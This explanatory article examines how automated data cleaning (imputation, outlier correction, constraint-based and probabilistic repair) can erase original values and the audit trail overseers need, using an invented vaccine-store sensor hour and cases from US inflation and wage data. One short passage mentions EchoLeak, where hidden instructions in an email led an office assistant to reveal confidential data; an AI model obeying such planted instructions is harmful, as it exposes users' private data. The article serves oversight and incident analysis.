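# How Automated AI Data Cleaning Can Destroy the Audit Trail That Oversight Depends On

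## Data cleaning, audit trails and what overseers need from a record

Data cleaning means changing recorded data to remove gaps, errors, duplicates or noise before use. Almost every organisation that keeps records does some. For a long time people cleaned data by hand or wrote fixed rules for software to apply. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards language-model agents that plan the cleaning and carry it out with little human involvement.

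An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who or what changed which data, when and why, with enough detail to recover earlier versions. Cleaning software can easily preserve this trail if it keeps the values it replaces and logs what it does. If it does neither, nobody can later tell estimates from measurements in the same column. This is a nuisance in any dataset, but a bigger problem when the data is also the evidence about how an AI system behaved.

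### The route of a data point

The following example is invented. An AI system controls the cooling of a vaccine store, which must stay at or below 8.0 °C. A sensor in the store takes a reading every five minutes. One hour of readings looks like this:

| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (°C) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | missing | missing | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

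Three readings are above the limit, and they come right after the gap. If the sensor worked and there was one continuous warm spell, the store was too warm for at least ten minutes (minute 30 to 40) and less than thirty (minute 15 to 45). The gap accounts for much of that uncertainty. But a failing sensor could also have dropped two readings and then returned three false ones, and the twelve entries alone don't show which happened.

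Each reading starts as an electrical signal in the probe. A logger turns the signal into a number, attaches a time and sends both to storage. In a hospital or a bank, the first step may be a clerk typing into a form. The original value is the value as first captured, before any cleaning. It needs context to mean anything. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US drug regulator to manufacturers, notes that the number 23 is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". It counts time stamps, instrument identifiers and audit trails among the metadata that should stay with a value.

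Next, a cleaning step reads the stored values and writes changed ones. The controller then uses the values to determine whether to cool harder, a dashboard plots them, and an engineer trains the next version of the controller on last year's readings. Last, perhaps months later, a pharmacist or an inspector reviews the data. The order can vary. Some devices clean the signal before they store anything, so the original value is never saved. In *Data Cleaning*, a guide for medical researchers, Van den Broeck, Cunningham and colleagues (2005) use the term "data flow" for the whole passage of data from one information carrier to the next, and they warn that errors can enter at any stage, including cleaning.

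Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what changed it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model of provenance published by the web standards body W3C, describes things, the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible for those activities. An agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so a provenance record can list a cleaning program as an agent.

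An audit trail has to let a reader work back to the data's earlier state, which a provenance note such as "cleaned, March" does not. Ordinary software logs often fall short too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logs, which programmers write to find bugs and which are not guaranteed to be complete, from audit records, which are meant as evidence. Audit records follow a fixed structure, are designed to include every event, reveal tampering, and can still be used for reconstruction when some information is missing.

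### What cleaning changes, and why most of it is useful

Three kinds of change matter most for the vaccine store. Imputation fills a missing value with an estimate, so here it would add numbers at minutes 20 and 25. Correction replaces a recorded value that a person or program judges to be wrong, most obviously 9.6, 10.2 and 9.4. Smoothing reduces noise by replacing each reading with a blend of neighbouring readings, so it would alter readings throughout the hour. Engineers call the wider family of such methods filtering.

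People have good reasons for all three. One is that raw data contains entries that no analysis should take at face value. The weather network described in *The Birmingham Urban Climate Laboratory* records −999 for each missing reading. A program that averaged the vaccine store's hour with that placeholder in both gaps would report about −161 °C. Van den Broeck and colleagues give examples from nutrition studies. A wrong date makes a child's age wrong, which distorts the weight-for-age score, and the study then counts a healthy child as underweight. Some repairs are hardly open to dispute, such as swapping the values back when a nurse has entered an infant's length under head circumference and vice versa.

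Another reason is that much software can't run on a series with gaps. *A data management and publication workflow for a large-scale, heterogeneous sensor network* notes that many analyses and models need continuous records. It also explains that much of the checking was automated because the network had too many sites and data streams for anyone to review properly every day. *Automated Data Quality Assessment of Marine Sensors* makes the same case for a network off Tasmania, where data arrives continuously and users want it immediately. The software there gave each reading an error bar to show how far it could be trusted. For temperature sensors, its error bars were within 50% of a human expert's about 80% of the time, and within a factor of three about 99% of the time. These estimates are useful, but a factor of three is a wide margin for deciding whether a store went over its limit.

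Every study has errors to deal with, so the old suspicion that data cleaning borders on manipulation, which Van den Broeck and colleagues describe, is mostly misplaced. They want a record for each data point of what looked wrong, what the diagnosis was, what kind of edit followed, when, and by whom. Automation makes that record more important because automated repair goes wrong too. Zhou and colleagues note that rule-based pipelines are prone to repairing values incorrectly, and that hallucination persists even in advanced agents.

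### Four ways to treat a doubtful value

Values that look like errors are hardest to clean when they might also be the most important data in the file. Van den Broeck and colleagues describe a child whose weight-for-age score is six standard deviations below the norm. Someone may have recorded the age or weight incorrectly, or the child may be extremely malnourished. An Australian project that put weather stations in schools had the same problem. Its data paper, *A citizen centred urban network for weather and air quality*, notes that some life-threatening natural events produce data that fail most automated quality checks. This is almost unavoidable, because simple checks look for readings far from the usual range, and emergencies produce such readings.

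Van den Broeck and colleagues give the researcher three options: correct the value, delete it or leave it unchanged. For someone who has to review the record later, it is more useful to divide the options by whether the original value survives. Suppose the cleaning software rates 5.1 as more plausible than the 10.2 at minute 35.

| Treatment | What storage holds for minute 35 | Can a reviewer recover 10.2? |
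|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 10.2 | Yes |
| Flag it | 10.2, marked "suspect" | Yes |
| Replace it and keep the original | 5.1, marked "estimated", with 10.2 in a second field | Yes |
| Replace it and lose the original | 5.1 | No |

Leaving a doubtful value unchanged preserves the record but doesn't help users who need clean input. Flags partly solve this problem, and environmental networks have used them for years. A flag is a marker stored beside a value to show that it was estimated, changed or doubted. The Birmingham network flags erroneous readings but keeps them, so that later users can decide what to do with them. Its software gives a severe flag to readings that fail relatively objective tests, such as the manufacturer's limits for the instrument, a milder one to readings that fail tests based on technicians' experience, and a separate one to missing data. The Ocean Observatories Initiative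 (OOI) likewise states in *Quality Control* that its automated tests flag data and never remove it. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags (version 1.2)* (2020), from the US ocean observing system, says that flags are meant to let both people and automated processes control what they do with the data afterwards. CMAR's *QC Overview*, from a Canadian marine research centre, includes a flag labelled "Suspect/Of Interest". The double label seems right, because software often can't determine which description applies when it flags a value.

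A controller needs a number, though, and can't do much with "suspect", so replacing the value while keeping the original is worth the extra storage. Research groups often do this with separate files. The project behind *A reduced-scale canyon street to study tree climate benefits* has a folder of raw data, a "qualified" file in which every value has a quality flag, and a "clean" file for non-experts, which has no flags and leaves failed values blank. Anyone who has all three versions can trace every change, but a user who received only the clean file can't tell whether a blank means a failed test or a dead sensor.

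Data cleaning can lose the original reading even when it doesn't invent a replacement. *An Operational In Situ Soil Moisture & Soil Temperature Monitoring Network* describes a Welsh network whose staff look through the data, remove readings they find erroneous from the database and mark them as missing. The network doesn't fill gaps, but it marks both missing and poor-quality data "N/A", so someone using the database can't tell a reading that never arrived from one that somebody rejected. If the vaccine store followed this practice and its software rejected the three high readings, the record for that hour would contain seven normal values and a 25-minute gap, and the breach would look like a communications fault.

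Of the four treatments, only replacing a value and losing the original destroys evidence. This is different from silent alteration, which is a change made without a flag, log entry or notice to the data's users. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A database may hold 5.1 with an accurate "estimated" flag but no trace of 10.2, so users know about the change even though the evidence is gone. Or an archive may keep the 10.2 in a backup while everybody works from an unmarked 5.1, so the evidence exists but nobody has a reason to look for it.

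The original can also survive to different degrees. Reconstructability is whether someone can recover the original values from what was kept, to a stated accuracy. Let *x* be an original value and *K* everything the archive still holds, including cleaned values, flags, log entries and backups. The value is reconstructable to accuracy *ε* if some procedure *R*, using only *K*, gives a result with |*R*(*K*) − *x*| ≤ *ε*. If the archive keeps 10.2 in a second field, *ε* is zero. If it holds only 5.1 and a log line reading "replaced values above 9.0", a reviewer can prove that the store breached its limit at minute 35 but not by how much, which may decide whether the vaccines are still usable. If it holds only 5.1, the original could have been any value the sensor can produce. US aviation rules on flight-recorder data depend on a test of this kind. Some cleaning passes it trivially. Turning "7th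 April 2021" into "20210407", an example from Zhou and colleagues, loses only the original date format.

### What overseers do with a record

An overseer here is anyone whose job includes checking a system, such as an operator on shift, an internal auditor, a regulator or an accident investigator. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, calls for an AI agent's decisions and actions to stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties" during and after its work. The EU AI Act is more specific about what the records are for. Its *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically so that people can identify when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it once it is on the market, and monitor how it operates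 when deployers use it. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Overseers use a record to notice an error, find its cause, assign responsibility, and test or retrain the system. Each task uses a different part of the record.

To notice an error, someone has to compare what a system did or reported with the ground truth, the best available record of what happened. For the vaccine store, the ground truth on temperature is the sensor's original values, because nothing else measured the air at minute 35. If a cleaning step has already changed 10.2 to 5.1, the comparison will show no error. Flags also help here, because a reviewer with ten thousand readings can use them to decide where to look first.

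To find the cause, investigators need to know what the system received, which may differ from what the sensor measured. Suppose the controller did nothing about the warm spell. If it received 10.2, the controller is at fault. If the cleaning step changed the reading to 5.1 first, the controller responded correctly to a false input and the fault lies upstream. Investigators can't distinguish these cases from an archive of only the original values or only the cleaned ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of every component of an AI agent, including filters and parsing code, to answer this kind of question.

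Ezell and colleagues also show what happens without such logs. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email make it reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those are different defects and probably need different fixes. Complete logs take up storage and, more seriously, put privacy at risk, since they contain whatever users typed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping everything for a default period and extending it where an incident needs investigation or the setting is risky. The period needs to be long enough that the original values still exist when an inspector arrives.

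Assigning responsibility for a change depends on an audit trail that shows who made it and why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was answering, with which settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix and on whose authority. In many current deployments, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. Their other scenario, an assistant that drafts clinical notes, is closer to data cleaning. Some patients' follow-up tests were late, and the hospital wants to know whether the assistant contributed. If the record system overwrites each draft with the clinician's final text, nobody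 can tell whether the assistant left out the follow-up or the clinician deleted it. Shared accounts can also obscure who made a change, even where a log exists. The FDA objects to shared logins because an entry made under one can't be traced to a unique individual, and a cleaning program that writes under an operator's login creates the same problem.

Testing and retraining require the most detailed records. To rerun an incident, Ezell and colleagues say, investigators need the complete inputs to the model, its exact version, and runtime details such as random seeds. To retrain, engineers need the original values and the flags so that they can decide which estimates belong in the training data. Without flags, they would train the next controller on the previous cleaner's estimates as if they were measurements. If the cleaner replaced the three high readings, the new training set also lacks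 the episode in that hour that the controller most needed to handle, as does any test that engineers build from the same archive. Van den Broeck and colleagues recommend a check that is also useful here, which is to run the analysis with and without the doubtful values, and with and without the imputed ones, to see whether the answer changes. For the vaccine store, it changes from three breaches to none, but an engineer can discover this only if the archive still holds 9.6, 10.2 and 9.4.

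## Filling in missing values

Imputation fills the gaps at minutes 20 and 25 in the vaccine store's sensor record with values that are plausible given other information. It can't recover what the sensor would have read. Imputation methods differ mainly in what information they use.

### From carrying forward to learned models

The simplest method repeats the last value, which puts 5.0 at both missing minutes. Mean imputation uses the average of the ten available readings. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap. The line rises from 5.0 at minute 15 to 9.6 at minute 30, or about 1.53 in each of three steps, which gives 6.5 and 8.1. An engineer could also copy the next reading backwards.

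| Method | Minute 20 | Minute 25 | Values over 8.0 °C in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Mean | 6.45 | 6.45 | 3 |
| Linear interpolation | 6.5 | 8.1 | 4 |
| Next value carried back | 9.6 | 9.6 | 5 |

The store's limit is 8.0 °C, so the choice of method determines whether the gap looks safe. Interpolation needs the reading after the gap, so a controller running live at minute 25 can't use it and will probably work from a carried-forward 5.0. If someone later fills the archive by interpolation, the record will show 8.1 at minute 25 and no response from the controller, which could then be blamed for ignoring a reading it never received.

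Regression estimates missing values from other columns. Suppose the store has a second probe near the door. An engineer fits a line, main temperature = *a* + *b* × door temperature, to the times when both readings exist, then uses it to estimate the main temperature in each gap. If the door probe warmed up at minute 20, the estimate rises too. This is an advantage over the methods in the table, which use no information from inside the gap.

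More elaborate methods extend the same idea. Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) fills every gap with a rough guess, then predicts each incomplete column from the others in turn and repeats the process many times. The missForest method does much the same with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A nearest-neighbour imputer finds the most similar rows and averages their values. Neural networks can fill gaps using patterns learned across a whole dataset, and some researchers now paste part of a table into a language model's prompt and ask it to fill in the blanks.

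The choice between carrying forward and interpolating recently mattered for US inflation figures. A government shutdown stopped the collection of consumer prices for October 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency estimates a missing rent from similar homes observed in the same month, and repeats the last collected rent only if there are none. Because there were no October rents, the software copied April's into October. Bowman and Brown of the Bureau later recalculated the rent index with other methods in *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026). Published rent inflation over the year to November was 2.96%. It would have been 3.23% with interpolation, and 3.50% with the alternative that gave the highest figure.

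The agency was open about all this. Its tables show a dash for October, with a footnote about the shutdown. It kept carrying values forward partly because a last-minute change of method could have looked like manipulation, which seems a fair reason to accept a fill it expected to be too low. But for seasonal adjustment, it filled the same month with the geometric mean of the September and November index values. The agency documented both choices, but someone who found an October number in an unlabelled file couldn't tell which method produced it.

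The error also went away after the agency surveyed the same homes again in April 2026. Bowman and Brown found that every version of the annual rate then agreed to within 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can now measure the vaccine store's temperature at minute 25. The other difference is that the shutdown had nothing to do with rents, whereas the gap in the store's readings may have had a lot to do with its temperature.

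### Why the values are missing

Following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by which data go missing. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any of the values, as when a radio link drops one message in fifty regardless of content. Data are missing at random, a rather misleading name, if the chance depends only on information still in the record, as when the link failed more often with the door open and the logger recorded when the door was open. Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself or on something unrecorded.

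Let *R* mark which values are missing, and split the data *Y* into an observed part, *Y*obs, and a missing part, *Y*mis. The probability of the pattern of gaps, *P*(*R* | *Y*obs, *Y*mis), equals *P*(*R*) in the "completely at random" case and *P*(*R* | *Y*obs) in the "at random" case. In the "not at random" case, it depends on *Y*mis even when *Y*obs is known.

A sensor that drops out during a fault usually belongs in that last category. For example, a failing power supply could stop both the store's compressor and its data logger. The temperature would then rise while nothing was being recorded, so the missing readings would be disproportionately high ones. Any method that learns from the remaining readings learns mostly from healthy periods, and will tend to fill the gap with normal temperatures. If the site also logs its supply voltage, and the voltage fully accounts for the dropouts,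 the data are missing at random and a regression that includes voltage has a decent chance of estimating the missing values well. This is a good reason to keep engineering records that no one needs day to day.

Researchers can't tell from the temperature column alone which mechanism produced its gaps, because the values they would need are missing. They need an outside record. *Trouble in the Tails* (Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2019) used one for American wages by linking survey answers to tax data. It found that people with very low or extremely high earnings were the most likely not to answer, according to the summary in *Five Decades of Union Wages, Nonunion Wages, and Union Wage Gaps* (Macpherson and Hirsch, 2021). A survey team with only the answers could have suspected this but not shown it.

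The gap is evidence, because two missed readings followed by 9.6 suggest that something happened between minutes 15 and 30. An investigator can check the power log or the door log for that time. If software fills in both readings as 5.0 without flagging them, it will look as if the store was fine until minute 25 and the logger never failed.

### Lost variation and hidden uncertainty

Imputation also changes a column's statistical properties. If a fraction *m* of the column's *n* entries are empty and each is filled with the mean of the rest, the mean stays the same, but the variance falls to (1 − *m*) times that of the measured values. Each filled value equals the mean, so it adds zero to the sum of squared distances from the mean, *S*. The variance therefore drops from *S*/((1 − *m*)*n*) to *S*/*n*.

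For the vaccine store, *m* is 2/12, and the variance falls from 4.66 to 3.88. If readings go missing completely at random, the filled column has about (1 − *m*) of the variance the full set of readings would have had. If the missing readings were unusually hot, the loss is typically larger. Either way, the store's temperature looks steadier than it was. Regression imputation also reduces the variance, though by less, because it puts every estimate exactly on the fitted line, while real readings scatter around it.

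Adding random scatter to each estimate restores the variance, but a reader of the file still can't tell how uncertain the estimates are. Multiple imputation, which Rubin also developed, deals with this by filling the gaps several times. The software draws *k* sets of plausible values and so produces *k* complete copies of the data. The analyst runs the same calculation on each copy *i*, which gives an estimate *Q*ᵢ and its ordinary sampling variance *U*ᵢ. Rubin's rule takes the average of the estimates, *Q̄*, as the final answer and gives it a total variance of

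*T* = *Ū* + (1 + 1/*k*) *B*, where *B* = Σ(*Q*ᵢ − *Q̄*)² / (*k* − 1).

*Ū* is the average of the *U*ᵢ and measures the uncertainty that would exist even with no gaps. *B* is the variance between copies and measures the uncertainty that comes from the gaps. The factor 1/*k* allows for having only a limited number of copies. Here are five invented fills for the store, with the average temperature over the hour as the quantity of interest:

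| Copy | Minute 20 | Minute 25 | Average for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

The final estimate is 6.6 °C, and *B* is 0.10. If sensor error alone gives each average a standard error of 0.1 °C, then *Ū* is 0.01 and *T* = 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.13. The standard error is the square root of *T*, 0.36 °C. An analyst who received only copy 3, with no flags, would report the same 6.6 °C with a standard error of 0.1 °C, because nobody can calculate *B* from a single copy. If the two filled values were flagged, the analyst still couldn't calculate *B*, but would know that 0.1 °C is too small and which values to impute again.

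The five copies also serve as a crude change log, since measured values are identical in all of them and any value that varies must be an estimate. They also give an inspector a more honest picture of minute 25 than either 5.0 or 8.1 alone, because the estimate is over the limit in three of the five copies. But this picture depends on the model behind the draws. If the model treats the gap as random when the sensor actually failed because of the heat, all five copies could show about 5 °C, and *B* would be misleadingly small.

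### What happened to American wage data

Filling in a column can also weaken its relationship with other columns. If the software fills in missing temperatures without using the door record, the filled values will have little connection to whether the door was open. The more values it fills this way, the weaker the link between open doors and warm spells will look. Economists have measured this effect in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households and a main source of wage data.

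Many people in the survey don't report their earnings. *Creating a consistent hourly wage series* (Schmitt, 2003) describes the method the Census Bureau uses to fill these gaps, called a hot deck. The software keeps a grid of cells, each standing for one combination of characteristics such as age, schooling, occupation and hours. Each cell holds the earnings of the last person with those characteristics who reported them, and the software copies that value to the next person who fits the cell but doesn't answer. Because the hot deck copies reported earnings, it largely avoids the loss of variance that comes with filling in means.

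But the grid, which had 14,976 cells after 1994, does not include union membership. If about a tenth of workers belong to a union, a union member who doesn't answer will get a non-member's wage about nine times in ten. Hirsch (2003) explains the resulting bias in *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects*, drawing on work with Edward Schumacher. Let Γ be the true wage gap between similar union and non-union workers, and Ω the share of earnings that are imputed. The full gap appears among people who answered, but almost none of it appears among people with imputed wages, because members and non-members received wages from the same mix of donors. The measured gap is therefore roughly (1 − Ω)Γ, which is too small by about ΩΓ. Hirsch and Schumacher call this error match bias.

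This error was large because about 30% of earnings were imputed. Hirsch puts the measured private-sector union wage gap for 2001 at 0.13 log points, or about 14%, and the gap corrected for match bias at 0.18, or about 20%. Some workers also misreport whether they are in a union, and correcting for that raises the estimate further. By 2021 about a third of earnings were imputed, and Macpherson and Hirsch put the bias at about a quarter of the true gap. *Trouble in the Tails* notes that match bias arises even if answers are missing at random. The bias also affects estimates unrelated to unions. In *Bias Corrected Estimates of GED Returns*, Heckman and LaFontaine (2006) found no direct economic return to the GED, a certificate that US high-school dropouts can earn, once they had corrected for hot-deck bias and differences in ability.

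The simple remedy is to exclude the imputed earnings, which leaves only a slight bias. But researchers can do this only if they know which earnings are imputed, and for long stretches the survey's files didn't mark them. Until 1978 the files left missing earnings blank. From 1979 they contained imputed values, and the estimated union gap suddenly dropped. Hirsch reports that economists were puzzled by the drop, much of which came from the change in the files. According to Macpherson and Hirsch, H. Gregg Lewis, whose surveys set the standard in the field, unknowingly included the imputed earnings in his 1979 estimate, although he distrusted the result.

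The hot deck sometimes removed real answers as well. Schmitt explains that between 1979 and 1988, if one earnings question lacked a valid answer, the software replaced the person's answers to all the earnings questions so that they would be consistent. That practice ended in 1989, but from then until 1993 the flags marked only about a fifth of the imputed earnings. Researchers could still find the rest because the files also had an "unedited" earnings field, which was blank where the person hadn't answered.

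After the survey was redesigned in January 1994, there were no valid flags for 20 months. The data archive IPUMS CPS lists the flag for weekly earnings as available from September 1995. Researchers disagree about what the files contain for those 20 months. Schmitt writes that the government imputed no earnings in that time because the new, larger grid didn't yet have a donor in every cell. Macpherson and Hirsch write that the files include imputed values that can't be identified. Their sample sizes suggest they are right. They count 169,884 workers with usable earnings in 1994, compared with 145,431 in 1993 and 117,965 in 1996, after excluding imputed earnings in those two years. If earnings had been left blank for people who didn't answer in 1994, that year's count should have been much lower.

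Specialists working from the same public files thus disagreed about whether anyone had filled in the missing wages. For 1994 and 1995, Macpherson and Hirsch estimate the union wage gap from everyone in the files, then raise the estimate by the amount of bias they find in 1996 and 1997. This corrects the average reasonably well, but it can't show whether a particular worker's 1994 wage was reported by that worker or copied from another.

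### Language models as imputers

A hot deck ignores whatever its designers left out of the grid. A language model might do better, since it has some information about almost every subject a column could describe. *Large Language models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models with six other imputers on 29 datasets. Twenty were public tables, mostly about health, education, finance and law. The other nine were synthetic, generated by the researchers so that no model could have seen them in training. The researchers deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values under each of the three mechanisms, then compared the fills with the originals.

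The table shows the typical error of the two best language models and two strong traditional methods, as a fraction of each column's range (the root-mean-square error divided by the maximum minus the minimum). The figures for public tables are averages over the three deletion rates.

| | Public, completely at random | Public, at random | Public, not at random | Synthetic, completely at random | Synthetic, at random | Synthetic, not at random |
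|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| MICE | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| missForest | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

On the public tables, these two language models performed best overall, and the other three did not clearly beat the traditional methods. On the synthetic tables, MICE performed best when values were missing completely at random or missing at random, and the results were nearly tied when values were missing not at random. Mangussi and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the models had learned in training. They had designed the test to reveal this effect, and they asked Gemini to name the 20 public datasets, reasoning that any table it could name was probably in its training data.

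That explanation is plausible, but it covers two possibilities. A model may have memorised the values of a famous table, or it may use general knowledge, such as that blood pressure tends to rise with age. The experiment can't separate the two, because synthetic columns have no real-world meaning and so remove both advantages. Even on a well-known breast cancer dataset from Wisconsin, no language model beat the traditional methods in any of the nine combinations of mechanism and deletion rate. The researchers suggest this was because the dataset has many columns, which they had to split over several prompts.

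A hospital's or factory's own records are not in any model's training data, so memorised values cannot help fill the gaps in them, though general knowledge may. A model trained on text about refrigeration could well infer that a cold store at 9.6 °C had been warming for a while, and fill an earlier gap with a value closer to 8 °C than to 5 °C. But that value is an estimate based on how such faults usually develop, and overseers most need an accurate record of unusual local events.

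The "not at random" results most closely match a sensor that fails in the heat, because the researchers made high values the most likely to disappear. Under this condition, all four methods were off by more than 40% of the range on the synthetic tables. In the vaccine store, where the readings run from 4.9 to 10.2, an error of that size is about 2.2 °C, enough to turn a true 9.6 into an apparently safe 7.4. Mangussi and colleagues treat the near-tie as encouraging for language models, but it could equally mean that none of the methods could make up for the evidence lost with the high values.

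Details of the set-up would also matter to an auditor. The prompt prohibited extended explanations and the answers "NaN" and "?". This kept the output tidy, but left a model no acceptable way to leave a value blank or explain why it had chosen a number. If a model failed three times to return a valid table, the software filled the gaps with column means. This happened in about 15% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano on the synthetic data, so a column labelled "filled by language model" would also have contained column means.

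The researchers measured hallucination as the rate of these failures, so they counted only malformed output. Gemini and Claude had no hallucinations by this measure, but both were less accurate than MICE on the synthetic tables when values were missing at random. Every value they filled in was a well-formed number that would have entered the record without raising an error.

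## Replacing values judged to be wrong

Filling a gap leaves the sensor's actual readings alone, but correction replaces them. Correction involves finding a suspicious value and then choosing a replacement. Software can stop after the first step and flag the value, but many tools do both at once. For example, MathWorks' *filloutliers* function takes a column of data and returns a copy with the outliers replaced. The user decides whether to keep the original column.

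Choosing the right replacement for a wrong value is much harder than detecting the error. *HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017) notes that combinations of error detectors had achieved precision (the share of flagged values that are wrong) above 0.6 and recall (the share of wrong values that are flagged) above 0.8 on several real datasets. In the paper's tests of three existing repair methods, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was below 0.35. In many cases a method made no correct repairs.

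### How the software decides

The simplest detector is a range check. Restat, Rodenhausen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* that when a value falls outside the permitted range, the software can change the value or somebody can widen the range. One common repair is to substitute the nearest permitted value. If the range for the vaccine store covers everything the probe can physically measure, all three high readings (9.6, 10.2 and 9.4 °C) pass. But if an engineer sets the top of the range to the store's own limit, 8.0 °C, the software changes all three to 8.0, and the record shows the hour as just within the limit.

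A second kind of detector measures how far each value lies from the median. Let *m* be the median and let MAD, the median absolute deviation, be the median of the distances |*x* − *m*|. The software treats *x* as an outlier if

|*x* − *m*| > 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Three scaled deviations is the default in MathWorks' function. Here is the rule applied to the store's ten observed readings, which have a median of 5.1:

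| Reading (°C) | 4.9 | 5.0 (three times) | 5.1 (twice) | 5.2 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Outlier? | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0.1, so the limit is about 0.44, and the software accepts anything from 4.66 to 5.54. It rejects only the three breaches. If it replaces them with the median and fills the two gaps the same way, the record for the hour will look complete, with every value between 4.9 and 5.2.

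A cruder rule, which flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, would have kept the three high readings, because they pull the mean up to 6.45 and the standard deviation to more than 2. Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)* calls the median method generally more effective, but warns that it can be too aggressive with values that aren't really extreme. In the store, the limit of 0.44 reflects how steady the temperature usually is, not what harms a vaccine. A harmless 5.6 would fail the test just as 10.2 does, and the better the cooling normally works, the narrower the band gets.

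Earlier corrections also affect later ones. Restat and colleagues warn that in the worst case this makes the data worse than if nobody had cleaned it. Once the three high readings have become 5.1, the MAD of those ten values drops to 0.05 and the limit to 0.22. If the software uses the cleaned hour as its baseline, it will reject a reading of 5.4 that it would have accepted using the original hour.

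Other software looks for values that contradict each other under constraints such as "one business has one zip code", and changes the data until no constraint is broken. Many repairs can achieve this, so the traditional approach picks the one that alters the fewest values. Rekatsinas and colleagues show how this fails, using four records from Chicago's restaurant inspections, all for the same address. Three give the same business name, but one of those has the zip code 60608 and the other two have 60609. The smallest repair changes 60608 to 60609, but 60608 was correct. The fourth record also has 60608, but with a different business name and the city misspelt "Cicago". Another constraint says that one zip code belongs to one city, so the fourth record conflicts with the record that the repair changes. Changing the zip code removes that conflict too, so the misspelling stays.

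Sometimes more than one repair makes the fewest possible changes. Suppose the rule for the vaccine store is that the temperature can't change by more than 2 °C in five minutes. The drop from 9.4 to 5.2 between minutes 40 and 45 breaks this rule, and fixing it takes changes to at least two readings. The software could lower 10.2 and 9.4 to 7.6 and 7.2, which leaves one reading above the store's maximum temperature. Or it could raise the 5.2 and 5.0 that follow to 9.0 and 7.0, which leaves four above it. Both repairs change two readings, so the software can't determine how often the store was too warm by counting changes.

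The rule may also be wrong. Restat and colleagues note that finding out whether the data or the rule is at fault usually takes a detailed investigation, and that correct data can start to break an old rule when the process behind the data changes. One remedy is to make rules less absolute. *A Formal Framework for Probabilistic Unclean Databases* (De Sa, Ilyas and colleagues, 2018) lets a constraint have a weight *w*, so that each violation multiplies the probability of a database by e^(−*w*) instead of ruling it out. A database can then contain two people with the same first and last name, which is unlikely but happens.

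Merging duplicates requires judging whether two records describe one event or two. Identical rows are easy to find, but Restat and colleagues point out that two separate observations may have the same properties. The store recorded 5.0 at minutes 0, 15 and 50. If an export rounds the times to the hour, those three readings look like copies, and so do the two readings of 5.1. When two records in a live stream contradict each other, the software has to treat the first to arrive as correct, because other programs have already used it. It would therefore keep a false 5.1 for minute 35 over a true 10.2 that arrived a second later.

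Probabilistic repair puts these clues together. De Sa and colleagues treat the observed database *J* as a distorted copy of an unknown clean database *I*, and look for the *I* that maximises

Pr(*I*) × Pr(*J* | *I*).

The first factor is how likely the clean data is, and the second is how likely errors are to turn it into what was observed. Suppose that a real warm spell like this one happens in one hour out of 10,000, while a faulty probe produces three such readings in one hour out of 1,000. The score for a real warm spell is about 0.0001 × 1, and the score for a normal hour with a faulty probe is about 1 × 0.001. The faulty probe is ten times as likely, so the software restores normal temperatures. It will be right about ten times in eleven. But the same readings always produce the same scores, so the software will erase every real warm spell that looks like this one.

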